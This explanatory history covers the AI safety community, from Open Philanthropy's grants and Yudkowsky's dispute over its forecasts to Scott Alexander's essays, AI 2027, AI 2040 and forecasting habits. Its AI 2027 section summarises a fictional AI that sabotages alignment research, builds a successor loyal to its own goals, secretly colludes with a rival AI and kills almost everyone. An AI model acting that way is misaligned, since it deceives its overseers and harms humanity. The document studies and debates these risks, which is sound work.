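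The evidence gave Karnofsky good reason to abandon his theory that experts had a hidden rebuttal. It was weaker support for MIRI's conclusions, since researchers who have not considered an argument have not confirmed it either. He also changed his mind while getting to know the people whose ideas he was judging, which can make anyone more generous. He acknowledged that the change might have been a mistake, but called it a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to fund AI safety.

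### Research at Open Philanthropy

Muehlhauser left MIRI in mid-2015, after about three and a half years as director, and went to work for his former critic at GiveWell, on the project that became Open Philanthropy. According to Coefficient Giving's *Luke Muehlhauser*, his research covered the social sciences, catastrophic risks, animal consciousness and forecasting.

In 2017 he published case studies on how young fields grow, including bioethics, geriatrics, environmentalism and the conservative legal movement in the United States. Muehlhauser found that funders had tried most of the obvious methods, such as paying for conferences, fellowships, courses and professorships, and that these often worked. AI safety had more in common with two of his less successful cases, cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology (the idea of building objects atom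 by atom). Both attracted public attention without winning over scientists in neighbouring fields, many of whom became hostile. A funder could learn from this that AI safety needed the respect of AI researchers. But Muehlhauser hand-picked his eight or so cases, so they cannot show how often the obvious methods fail.

That December he published a guide to "reasoning transparency", which means writing so that readers can tell how much to trust each claim. He advised authors to open with their main conclusions, point out which considerations matter most to them, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what supports it. For example, instead of "studies show that the programme works", an author might write "I think it is about 70 per cent likely that the programme works; I read two of the studies closely and only the summaries of the other nine". Readers can then decide which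 parts to check and more easily find any remaining mistakes.

### Grants for AI governance

Muehlhauser later moved from research into grantmaking on AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and company practices that shape how people develop and use AI. His team has spent almost no time promoting particular policies. Because it is unclear how large the risks are, which are the most worrying and when they might arrive, the team has mostly paid for training people and for basic research. Its grantees often disagree, and some have argued for opposite policies.

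The best-known early grant was $55 million in January 2019 to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. That was about a hundred times the Singularity Institute's budget ten years earlier, and nearly twice what Open Philanthropy had granted to OpenAI in 2017. Other major recipients include:

- the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began at FHI;
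- the RAND Corporation, a large American policy institute, which received more than $15 million in 2023;
- the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in Congress and federal agencies;
- Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress.

Some of this money has caused controversy. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Horizon fellows were working on AI policy in congressional offices. Critics told *Politico* that Open Philanthropy's network was drawing attention away from present harms, such as biased software, and towards speculative disasters. Muehlhauser's policy of not promoting particular laws does not fully answer this criticism, because a funder also influences policy by choosing which experts to train.

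The programme also depends heavily on Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, which supplied most of the money Open Philanthropy directed. Good Ventures told Muehlhauser's team that it was not the right funder for some conservative AI policy groups. In late 2024 Muehlhauser said that other donors had millions of dollars available for such work, and that his team had found only a few good opportunities despite years of searching. A critic on the EA Forum replied that the team did not know most of the people who could do this work.

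Muehlhauser is now Coefficient Giving's managing director for AI governance and international policy. AI has received a minority of the organisation's money, far less than global health and development.

### Yudkowsky's charge

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of having been badly wrong about AI when it mattered. He believed that the organisation and its allies in Oxford had expected human-level AI to take at least 30 years and had put the chance of ruin below 10 per cent. In his view, they had reached these beliefs through bad reasoning, used them to decide whom to fund, and promoted them at the expense of better ones. He invited people with inside knowledge to prove him wrong. He asked whether anyone who expected AI sooner, or thought it more dangerous, had controlled substantial funds before ChatGPT's release in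 November 2022, and said that tolerance of dissent in discussions would not impress him.

His main example was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which gave 2050 as the median date for AI that would transform the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra's method had three steps:

1. Estimate how much computing it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020. Cotra used six comparisons with biology. Her middle estimates ran from about 10^28 calculations, based on what a human brain does while growing up, to 10^41, based on the whole of evolution.
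2. Assume that better methods reduce the requirement over time. Cotra had it halve every two to three and a half years, depending on the comparison, up to a limit.
3. Estimate how much computing developers will be able to afford each year, and find when they can afford enough.

Yudkowsky thought the comparisons were meaningless, because engineers do not build AI by the methods that produced brains. A defender of the report replied that people had tried comparing natural and artificial designs in a few cases with known answers, and that the method "kinda sorta works". Cotra's highest estimate was ten trillion times her lowest, so the date depended heavily on how much weight she gave each comparison.

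Yudkowsky also criticised a report by Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, that put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent. Carlsmith had divided the disaster into six steps, from the feasibility of such AI to the loss of humanity's future, and multiplied their probabilities:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy, because almost anything looks unlikely if you divide it into enough steps and are a little too doubtful about each. If Carlsmith had raised each of the first five numbers by 0.10, his answer would have been 12 per cent. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent in 2022.

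### What insiders replied

One long reply came from the person who had overseen Open Philanthropy's AI work from 2016 to 2022, evidently Karnofsky. In 2021 he had put the chance of transformative AI at 50 per cent by 2060 and at least 10 per cent by 2036. He now thought it more likely than not by about 2031, and accepted that his earlier forecast might count as bad. But he argued that a bad forecast didn't have to lead to bad decisions. He had considered a 10 per cent chance by 2036 ample reason to act urgently, and had spent a lot of time working out what to fund if only ten, five or three years remained.

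Others supported him on this. One commenter said that many staff thought they could do more good in scenarios where AI came early and was dangerous, so they aimed most of their AI safety funding at those. The commenter added that their grants would have been very different if they had assumed that AI was more than 30 years away and the risk was below 10 per cent. Another, who had worked at a research centre funded by Open Philanthropy, recalled a staff member refusing to share an opinion in case grantees adapted their views to it. Yudkowsky suspected that researchers still knew what their funder wanted to hear.

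Toby Ord's reply to Yudkowsky on the EA Forum weakened the charge against Oxford. Ord described a 2017 exercise in which eight people, many of them well-known FHI staff, wrote down when they expected human-level AI. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034, which was only 17 years away at the time. William MacAskill wrote that his own views had been wrong, but that nobody should treat them as representative of Oxford.

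Yudkowsky also saw bias in the contest Open Philanthropy held in 2023 for essays that might change its views on AI. He said that all the prize money went to people arguing for later dates or lower risk. He also thought that forecasters it consulted had learned to give cautious answers. But in 2022, a group of forecasters with excellent records on other subjects predicted that the most expensive AI training run of 2024 would cost $35 million, while Cotra had predicted in 2020 that one would cost $1 billion by 2025. Forecasters trying to please Open Philanthropy would have given much higher figures, so they most likely just underestimated AI, as most people did.

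Yudkowsky's dates are less clear than Cotra's. In 2017 he bet, partly as a joke, that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. One commenter thought this and a later tweet implied a median of 2028 to 2030, and considered his record only slightly better than Cotra's. Yudkowsky replied that saying "I don't know" is better than publishing a detailed estimate based on false premises. By the end of 2026, when Christiano thought superintelligence might be only a year away, a median of 2050 for human-level AI looked much too late. That date is less clearly wrong for the economic transformation Cotra was trying to predict.

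Muehlhauser, who controlled large grants well before ChatGPT, may be the best answer to the question Yudkowsky asked. He says that since 2010 his personal view has been that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like current conditions, everyone will probably die or lose nearly all power. He adds that he is less sure when he takes other people's opinions into account, and that he has not consistently thought such an outcome more likely than not. Even so, his views were far from those Yudkowsky attributes to the people who controlled the money.

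Yudkowsky compared Open Philanthropy to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship who tells passengers heading for the lifeboats that the ship has a 10 per cent chance of sinking within a week. The insiders replied that in 2020 hardly anyone was heading for the lifeboats, and that even a 10 per cent chance of advanced AI by 2036 was a much bolder claim than most people would accept. But Open Philanthropy's best-known forecast was still 2050, and members of the public who trusted its careful reasoning had reason to think advanced AI was decades away.

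## How did Scott Alexander bring these arguments to a wider public?

Scott Alexander trained as a psychiatrist and wrote in his spare time. He has never run an AI safety organisation or done technical research on AI. Most of his readers would not have opened a report by MIRI or Open Philanthropy, and some of them ran AI companies.

### The posts as Yvain

Alexander joined LessWrong in its first weeks under the name Yvain. In his posts, he often took a finding from psychology and considered what it meant for everyday arguments. In "Generalizing From One Example" (April 2009), he described a nineteenth-century dispute about whether people literally see pictures in their minds. The scientist Francis Galton asked people about this and found that some saw vivid images and others saw none, though both groups had assumed everyone was like them. Alexander thought people make the same mistake about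 one another's feelings and motives.

Earlier that month, in *Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great* (2009), he had questioned the value of the forum's whole project. He used "extreme rationality" to mean techniques from LessWrong and similar sources that go beyond what an intelligent, scientifically literate person already knows. He agreed that ordinary rationality has massive benefits, but saw little sign that these techniques made anyone more successful. He suspected that people more often lack the willpower to act on a good answer than the skill to find one.

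Readers countered with examples such as Google's use of prediction markets and the investors Warren Buffett and Charlie Munger. Neither Google nor the investors had learned to reason from the forum. Another contributor thought a doctor would gain little from the forum because medicine already has a large literature on evidence and decisions. CFAR's disappointing 2015 results on bias fit Alexander's view better than his critics'.

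He also ran the forum's surveys, first in 2009 and then every year from 2011 to 2014. Replies grew from fewer than 200 to a peak of more than 1,600. In 2012 and 2013, more respondents named an engineered pandemic than an unfriendly AI as the disaster most likely to kill most of humanity by 2100.

### Essays for new readers

In February 2013 Alexander moved most of his writing to his blog, Slate Star Codex. It covered psychiatry, politics and medical research, so someone who came for a post about antidepressants might also read one about AI.

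"Meditations on Moloch" (July 2014) takes its title from a god in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". Alexander used the name for competition that leaves everyone worse off although nobody wants it to. Anyone who gives up some other value to compete better gains an advantage, and the others have to copy them or lose, until nobody is ahead and the value is gone.

One of his examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month. A filter that stops the waste costs $300 a month.

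| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 500 | $200 | $500 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

An owner who removes a filter gains $299, however many others have done the same. If every owner does this, they all earn nothing. A rule that forces everyone to keep a filter would restore the $700. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of competing AI developers, finished the year before, works in much the same way, with safety in place of filters.

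Alexander argued that such traps had been bearable partly because people had spare resources and physical limits. For example, no employer could make them work without sleep. He expected technology to remove these protections. He concluded that only a superintelligence that shared human values would be strong enough to stop destructive competition everywhere.

In "Moloch Hasn't Won" (2019), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Alexander's argument, taken literally, predicts a world with almost nothing good left in it. Since plenty of good things survive, he thought competition that fierce must be rare and that people should study what restrains it. His reply is a stronger objection to the essay's description of the present than to its forecast, because Alexander expected those restraints to fail later.

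In 2015 many journalists treated AI risk as a worry of outsiders such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Alexander responded with "AI Researchers on AI Risk", which quoted concerned people in the field, including Stuart Russell and Shane Legg. He also quoted sceptics, and argued that the two sides wanted much the same thing, since both thought that a few capable people should start work on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban AI research. Because he chose whom to quote, his list could not show how common each view was. Katja Grace and her colleagues provided better evidence in 2016 by surveying 352 machine learning researchers. The median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

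Alexander's "Superintelligence FAQ" (2016) explained the argument to beginners through a series of questions. It pointed out, for example, that an AI whose only goal was to end cancer could achieve it by killing everyone. LessWrong's editors later added a note that the FAQ was out of date on modern systems such as GPT-4, but still recommended it as an introduction.

### An objection to OpenAI

OpenAI's founders announced the organisation in December 2015. Its co-chairs, Musk and Sam Altman, wanted many people, rather than one company, to have powerful AI, and Altman said that everyone would be able to use whatever the group developed. Alexander replied within days in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a group in the 1920s that fears one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. Its physicists invent a bomb that anyone can build from car parts, but it destroys half the world if the builder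 makes a mistake. The group posts the instructions to every household, and disaster follows.

Musk and Altman had discussed what would happen if a "Dr. Evil" used their AI. Alexander thought a more likely danger was a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has less work to do, so Dr. Good can win only by attracting the best researchers and getting well ahead. If Dr. Good publishes each discovery, Dr. Amoral can download it and skip the tests, so the most careless developer in the world sets the pace.

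Alexander acknowledged that this argument depends on two assumptions. The first is a fast takeoff. He gave the example of an AI that is as clever as a cow on 1 January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, by 1 February. The second is that AI is hard to control. He wrote that if progress is slow and control is easy, many people will have AIs of similar strength, and OpenAI's plan makes the most sense. AI models have since taken years to get from school arithmetic to research mathematics, which counts against a takeoff as sudden as his example, but nobody yet knows how fast the remaining progress to superintelligence will be.

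Alexander gave little weight to the fear that motivated OpenAI. He thought governments would restrain a company that grew too powerful, and that even a world run by Google's co-founder Larry Page would be a minor problem compared with extinction.

The essay reached the people it criticised. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent Musk a link to it in an email later reproduced by Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter of leaked and court-released correspondence. Hassabis warned that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might be very dangerous. The same day Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, gave his colleagues his view, which Willison (2024), a programmer, quoted on his blog. Sutskever agreed that in a hard takeoff, open publication would help someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware to build an unsafe AI. He thought OpenAI should "start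 being less open" as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy in the meantime, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

OpenAI became much more secretive, as Sutskever had proposed, but that does not prove Alexander changed its course. The founders may already have favored secrecy, and a company with expensive products also has commercial reasons for it.

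Bill Hibbard, one of the Singularity Institute's associates in 2012, publicly defended openness in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which cited Alexander's essay. Hibbard wanted public opinion to turn against large, secret AI projects, and expected the first human-level AI to need large amounts of computing power. If so, the essay's Dr. Amoral would need that computing power as well as the download. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) reported that AI safety researchers disagreed about openness, and thought many people were right to fear that a few would control the technology and choose its values.

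### The New York Times and a new blog

In June 2020 Alexander deleted Slate Star Codex after Cade Metz, a reporter at *The New York Times*, told him that an article he was preparing about the blog would include Alexander's full name. Alexander wrote under his first and middle names. He said that patients might find the blog, that he had received death threats and that he could lose his job. The newspaper normally identifies the people it writes about, and his surname was not hard to find. Thousands of people signed a petition asking the paper to leave his surname out.

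Alexander published his surname himself in January 2021, when he started a new blog, Astral Codex Ten, on the newsletter platform Substack. The *Times* article, published in February, presented the old blog as a guide to how Silicon Valley's AI leaders think, and criticised its tolerance for offensive views, including on race. Alexander called the article misleading and objected especially to a passage that used his post about poverty to link him with Charles Murray, a writer known for claims about race and intelligence. Hassabis's email supports the article's claim about the blog's influence.

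Alexander also gives out money through the new blog. In the first round of ACX Grants, at the end of 2021, he and other donors gave about $1.5 million to some forty projects, in many fields besides AI safety. *AI Futures Project*, a page on an unofficial wiki about the blog, quotes his account of a later grant of $30,000 to Bengusu Ozcan, whose team explains scenarios of advanced AI to policymakers in the European Union. He has also recommended grants for technology to monitor activity in AI data centres. The sums are small for the field, where Open Philanthropy's grant for the think tank at Georgetown was more than 1,800 times as large as Ozcan's.

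### AI 2027

Alexander probably reached his largest audience on AI in April 2025, when he, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how superhuman AI might arrive. Kokotajlo, the lead author, had posted a forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like" on LessWrong in August 2021. He correctly predicted models that write out their reasoning, limits on AI chip exports and $100 million training runs. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that the old post could pass for a slightly garbled history of the following four years. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after he wrote it. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel.

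The other authors were Eli Lifland, a forecaster with an outstanding record; Thomas Larsen, who had worked at MIRI; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who forecast computing power and security. Lifland described the work in an interview with Filan (2026), *50 – Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, and Larsen joined about six months later. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the story away and started again. They also ran about 25 exercises in which people played companies and governments, and took comments from more than 100 readers.

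Alexander volunteered to make the story enjoyable to read. The site credits him with "the fun parts" and the rest of the team with the boring ones. According to Lifland, Alexander spent much less time on it than the others but probably contributed a great deal to its success by rewriting several drafts. He was never an employee, though he joined Kokotajlo for an interview with Patel. *AI Futures blogging and AMA* lists posts he wrote or co-wrote for the project's blog, including one on why the team expected America to stay ahead of China.

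The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain:

| Period | Events in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2025 | AI agents are impressive but unreliable, and few people use them for everyday errands |
| Early 2026 | AI makes progress in AI software 1.5 times as fast as people could alone |
| Early 2027 | AI can do almost all coding; China steals OpenBrain's best model |
| Rest of 2027 | AI systems build better AI systems, and reach superintelligence in about a year |

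OpenBrain's staff then find signs that their AI is sabotaging alignment research, and someone leaks the evidence to *The New York Times*. China is only a few months behind. A committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down, and the story splits into two endings.

In the "race" ending, the company carries on. Its AI designs a successor loyal to the AI's own goals, and robots build more robots until machines run the economy. The American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace deal that secretly serves them both. In 2030, when they no longer need people, they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company takes a few months to switch to a safer design, which works.

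The authors thought the race ending was more likely. They included the happy ending partly because a single ending might have made them look too certain. They also tried to write a version in which humanity takes much longer to solve alignment and still survives, but Lifland said they could not make the international politics believable, so the happy ending relies on luck. Many details of both endings are unlikely on their own. Lifland recalled putting the probability of the goals they chose for the AI at perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

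Nearly a million people visited the site within weeks, and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio recommended it. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year but gave the years after it a higher combined probability, though many readers took the title as a firm prediction. When the story came out, Kokotajlo gave AI an even chance of matching top experts at almost everything by 2028, and Lifland gave it an even chance by 2031.

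### The argument about the timeline model

The site supported its dates with several technical appendices. The one on timelines estimates when AI will become a "superhuman coder", able to do any programming task that a leading company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal examined this appendix in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

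One of its two methods starts from a measurement by METR. An AI's 80 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes four times out of five. In early 2025 this was about 15 minutes. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, which at 2,000 working hours a year is a little over 16 doublings from 15 minutes.

The forecasters split most of their probability between two curves. In the first, every doubling takes 4.5 months, so 16.3 doublings take about 73 months. In the second, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, so the first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6, and all 16.3 take 37 months. The model shortened both total times further to account for AI speeding up its own development.

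Titotal's main target was the second curve. The times add up to

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months,

even for an infinite number of doublings. After 45 months the horizon is infinite, wherever it started. A Reddit user had tested this by changing the starting point in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the single most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. The choice of 10 per cent mattered enormously, yet the forecasters had not allowed for any uncertainty about it. Titotal also found a mistake in the code and thought the arguments for this kind of curve were weak.

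Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that December in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They had paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding errors. With Lifland's settings, the corrections moved this method's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to 30 per cent. Lifland and Kokotajlo still defended the accelerating curve, and now thought they should have given it more weight. They argued that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, so if such an AI is possible, the horizon must at some point rise faster than a steady doubling.

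Their argument shows that the curve must eventually bend upwards, but not that the bend had begun by 2025 or that each doubling should take 10 per cent less time than the last, and the forecast date depended on both. The forecast also influenced the story less than readers might have assumed. Lifland told Filan that the team set the story in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median when they began. They built the timeline model later, when moving the events to another year would have required a lot of rewriting.

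Titotal suspected that AI 2027 spread so widely because it combined a gripping story with serious-looking research. In a discussion of *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a contributor who had worked on the presentation replied that the team had tried hard to make it persuasive only if its claims were true. Alexander's prose makes that difficult, because his scenes are equally vivid whether the model behind them is right or wrong.

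### How the predictions have fared

The authors have continued to publish revised dates. The medians below are all for AI that matches top experts. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the first two rows, and the third is calculated from the shift of about a year and a half in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
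|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In 2025 they moved their dates later because progress was disappointing. In 2026 they moved them earlier, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected, and that summer they moved them slightly earlier again.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they assessed their own forecasts and estimated that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as in their scenario.

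| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by the middle of the year | The best score was 74.5% |
| Annual revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| A company worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI reached this in October |
| A lead of three to nine months for one company | The top American companies were within about two months of one another |
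| Agents for everyday errands struggle to become popular | Correct |

The AI Futures Project judged the early part of its 2026 story, titled "Coding Automation", very accurate, and programmers did adopt coding agents rapidly. In the middle of the year, the story has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and prioritizing computing power, but the AI Futures Project saw no sign of this. Its forecast of the gap between the best American and Chinese models was nearly right, at about six months compared with its later estimate of seven. Its largest error was expecting people to care more about AI, since the survey it had chosen showed no rise.

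By the summer of 2026 the authors estimated that overall progress was at 70 to 90 per cent of the story's pace. Some of the apparent acceleration arose because they had stopped scoring several old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. At three-quarters of the story's pace, by the middle of 2027 companies would have an AI that they would rather keep than all their human programmers.

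AI has progressed somewhat more slowly than in the story, but faster than most forecasters expected. Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters had underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they saw only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions with million-dollar prizes, by the end of the year, but it solved one within months.

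### AI 2040

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project released a second scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), and presented it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The site lists Larsen, Dean, Brendan Halstead, Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo as authors. Alexander explained in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the text includes some of his writing, though less than AI 2027 did. He and the team left his name off partly for that reason and partly so that he could discuss the plan freely.

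In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened. The United States and China agree in 2029 to prevent a race. They find an estimated 98.5 per cent of the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that both countries can inspect. They then jointly raise the limit on AI capabilities, pausing in the mid-2030s when AIs roughly match the most brilliant people. Vast numbers of these AIs, confined to guarded data centres, spend years on the alignment problem before anyone builds a superintelligence in 2040.

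The plan limits the delay on the expectation that the agreement will weaken over time. Treaties collapse, better technology makes secret projects easier, and a country that had hidden the remaining 1.5 per cent of chips might build something dangerous in a little over ten years. One reader of the release post doubted the plan's politics, arguing that a government that really believed in superintelligence would take over the AI companies.

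Alexander's emphasis has changed since 2015, when he thought a world run by one company mattered little compared with the risk of extinction. He now describes the likely result of an uncontrolled race as "oligarchy or extinction". The plan he supports would make all AI research public, much as OpenAI's founders once promised. But it would first put nearly all the chips under inspection, so Dr. Amoral could read the research but would have almost no uninspected chips to run it on.

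## Which ideas and habits of thought carried over?

Alexander's fear of a race between careless developers lasted from 2015 to 2026. Comparing dated documents can show which other ideas and habits carried over. An idea or habit counts if a writer used it on the forum before 2014 and again in a later paper, policy or decision. Each of the seven writers has at least one plausible example.

| Writer | Before 2014 | Later |
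|---|---|---|
| Wei Dai | Doubts that a small team would get the philosophy right (2012) | Posts on illegible safety problems (November 2025) |
| Paul Christiano | How to use an AI that nobody trusts, since checking a proof is easier than finding one (December 2010) | Debate between AIs in front of a weaker judge (2018) |
| Stuart Armstrong | Making an AI indifferent to being shut down (2010) | The paper "Corrigibility" (January 2015) |
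| Luke Muehlhauser | Read the existing research first (January 2011) | Case studies of how young fields grow (2017) |
| Anna Salamon | People rarely act strategically without practice (September 2010) | CFAR's workshops (2012 to 2020) |
| Scott Alexander | Surveys of what forum users believed and how sure they were (early 2010s) | Essay on AI forecasters (November 2026) |
| Carl Shulman | Rival states have a reason to agree on limits to AI (2009) | Support for a binding international agreement (2024) |

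Shulman's pair of documents is the weakest, because the early one is a conference paper rather than a forum post. A pair also shows only that someone kept an idea, not that the idea came from LessWrong. Dai, for example, had worried about AI since 1994, before LessWrong existed, and people who write this much are bound to repeat themselves. The evidence is better where a forum habit became part of how an organisation works.

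### Confidence as a number

Outsiders tend to notice first that these writers attach percentages to their beliefs. On LessWrong, Muehlhauser (2013) summarised *How to Measure Anything*, a book by the business consultant Douglas Hubbard. Hubbard trains people to give ranges that they are 90 per cent sure contain the right answer. Beginners usually make their ranges too narrow, and in some studies half the ranges did not contain the right answer.

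One of Hubbard's exercises is the equivalent bet test. Suppose you have given a range that you think is 90 per cent likely to contain the year Newton published his law of gravitation. You can either win $1,000 if the true year is in your range, or spin a dial that pays $1,000 nine times out of ten. If you would rather spin the dial, you are less than 90 per cent sure of your range and should widen it, and if you would rather bet on the range, you should narrow it. When you have no preference between the two bets, you are 90 per cent sure of your range.

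The decision analysts Carl Spetzler and Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein described the equivalent bet test in 1975, according to *Improve Your Estimations with the Equivalent Bet Test* (2019), and Hubbard revived it in 2007. In the 1920s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey had proposed measuring belief by the bets a person would accept. LessWrong took up the practical exercises late. *How to calibrate your confidence intervals* reports second-hand that most people on the forum and at CFAR did not know Hubbard's method, although CFAR had its own calibration games.

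Calibration is the clearest case of a forum habit becoming an organisation's practice. Three years after his post, Muehlhauser was in charge of improving forecasts at Open Philanthropy. In *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, Muehlhauser (2016) gave examples of the probabilities behind its grants, such as a 20 per cent chance that a criminal justice campaign would succeed. He had just taken one of Hubbard's online courses, where he watched two newcomers go from gross overconfidence to perfect calibration in one session. Open Philanthropy paid the company Spark Wave to build a calibration program for its staff and the public, which came out in December 2018 (Muehlhauser, 2018).

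Calibration is a limited skill, though. If half the statements on a list are true, someone who answers "true, 50 per cent" to every one has perfect calibration but tells you nothing about which ones are true. Muehlhauser pointed this out himself, and suspected that knowledge of the subject does more to help people separate likely statements from unlikely ones. Hubbard reported that 80 per cent of his trainees reached perfect calibration within hours, but this was on trivia questions, and he sells the training. In one of the forum's surveys, veterans were no better calibrated than newcomers.

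### Betting and keeping score

A bet penalises exaggeration. In early 2022 Christiano recorded a disagreement with Yudkowsky about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at about 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at 16 per cent or more. They staked their reputations rather than money. Under a common scoring rule, a forecaster gains one "bit" of credit for giving the actual outcome twice the probability that the other forecaster gave it. Had no AI succeeded, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky won.

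The habit of betting on beliefs came from economics. Robin Hanson had promoted betting markets on scientific questions since about 1990, long before he and Yudkowsky shared a blog. Muehlhauser's example is better documented than Christiano's, since the imaginary bets in his 2013 post led to real forecasts about grants. By October 2016, both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had begun to publish such forecasts, though Muehlhauser admitted that at first nobody was putting much effort into making sure the forecasts could be checked later.

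In November 2026 Alexander reported that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, with general chatbots about six months behind. He hoped such forecasts could soon guide AI policy and grants, because rationalists and effective altruists are easily persuaded to use them. But a funder needs to know what effect a grant would have. If think tanks that receive grants do better than those that don't, the money may have helped, or the funder may have picked the ones that would have succeeded anyway.

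Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are studying this with Freeciv, a copy of the strategy game *Civilization*. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which nobody can do with a real election or grant. When the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") than on ordinary ones. AI forecasters also have a poor record on AI progress, the subject these funders most want forecasts about.

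### Christiano's 4 per cent

In a footnote to his statement on joining OpenAI's board in September 2026, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He wrote that most people could die if it happened, so the figures are not estimates of human extinction.

The two numbers imply that he expected the risk to grow. If it stayed at 4 per cent a year, the total over three years would be about 11.5 per cent (1 − 0.96³). To reach 15 per cent, it has to average about 6 per cent a year in the second and third years.

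Christiano described the figures as a way of stating his subjective beliefs and "communicating roughly how big I think the problem is". He said he had no model that produces precise or stable estimates, so the difference between 4 and 5 per cent means little, and his numbers could change.

His other statements, taken at face value, imply a risk much higher than 4 per cent. Two months after giving that figure, he told Patel there was a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year without a slowdown, and he expected people to lose control of it unless alignment improved. These statements are consistent with 4 per cent if he thought it likely that developers would slow down or alignment would improve in time. He may also have given weight to the views of more optimistic people, since he called his figure an "all-things-considered" risk, or he may have become more worried by November.

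The figures are also hard to compare with his earlier ones. The forum post *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces his estimates from 2023, when he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, with 15 points for systems that people build and the rest for later systems that AIs build. Those estimates had no three-year limit, so a 15 per cent risk by 2029 is a much more urgent claim than the 15 per cent of 2023.

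Waiting a year will not show whether Christiano was right. If nothing terrible happens, he will have given that outcome a probability of 96 per cent, and someone who put the risk at 1 per cent will have given it 99 per cent. It would take about 75 such years for the evidence to favour the lower estimate of risk by ten to one, and nobody expects the risk to stay constant for that long.

In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (March 2023), Alexander collected several people's estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave 2 per cent, William MacAskill 3, Christiano 10 to 20, Eli Lifland 35 and Yudkowsky more than 90. All of them took the danger seriously and knew one another's arguments fairly well, so stating numbers had shown how far apart they were but had not brought them together.

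### Changing one's mind in public

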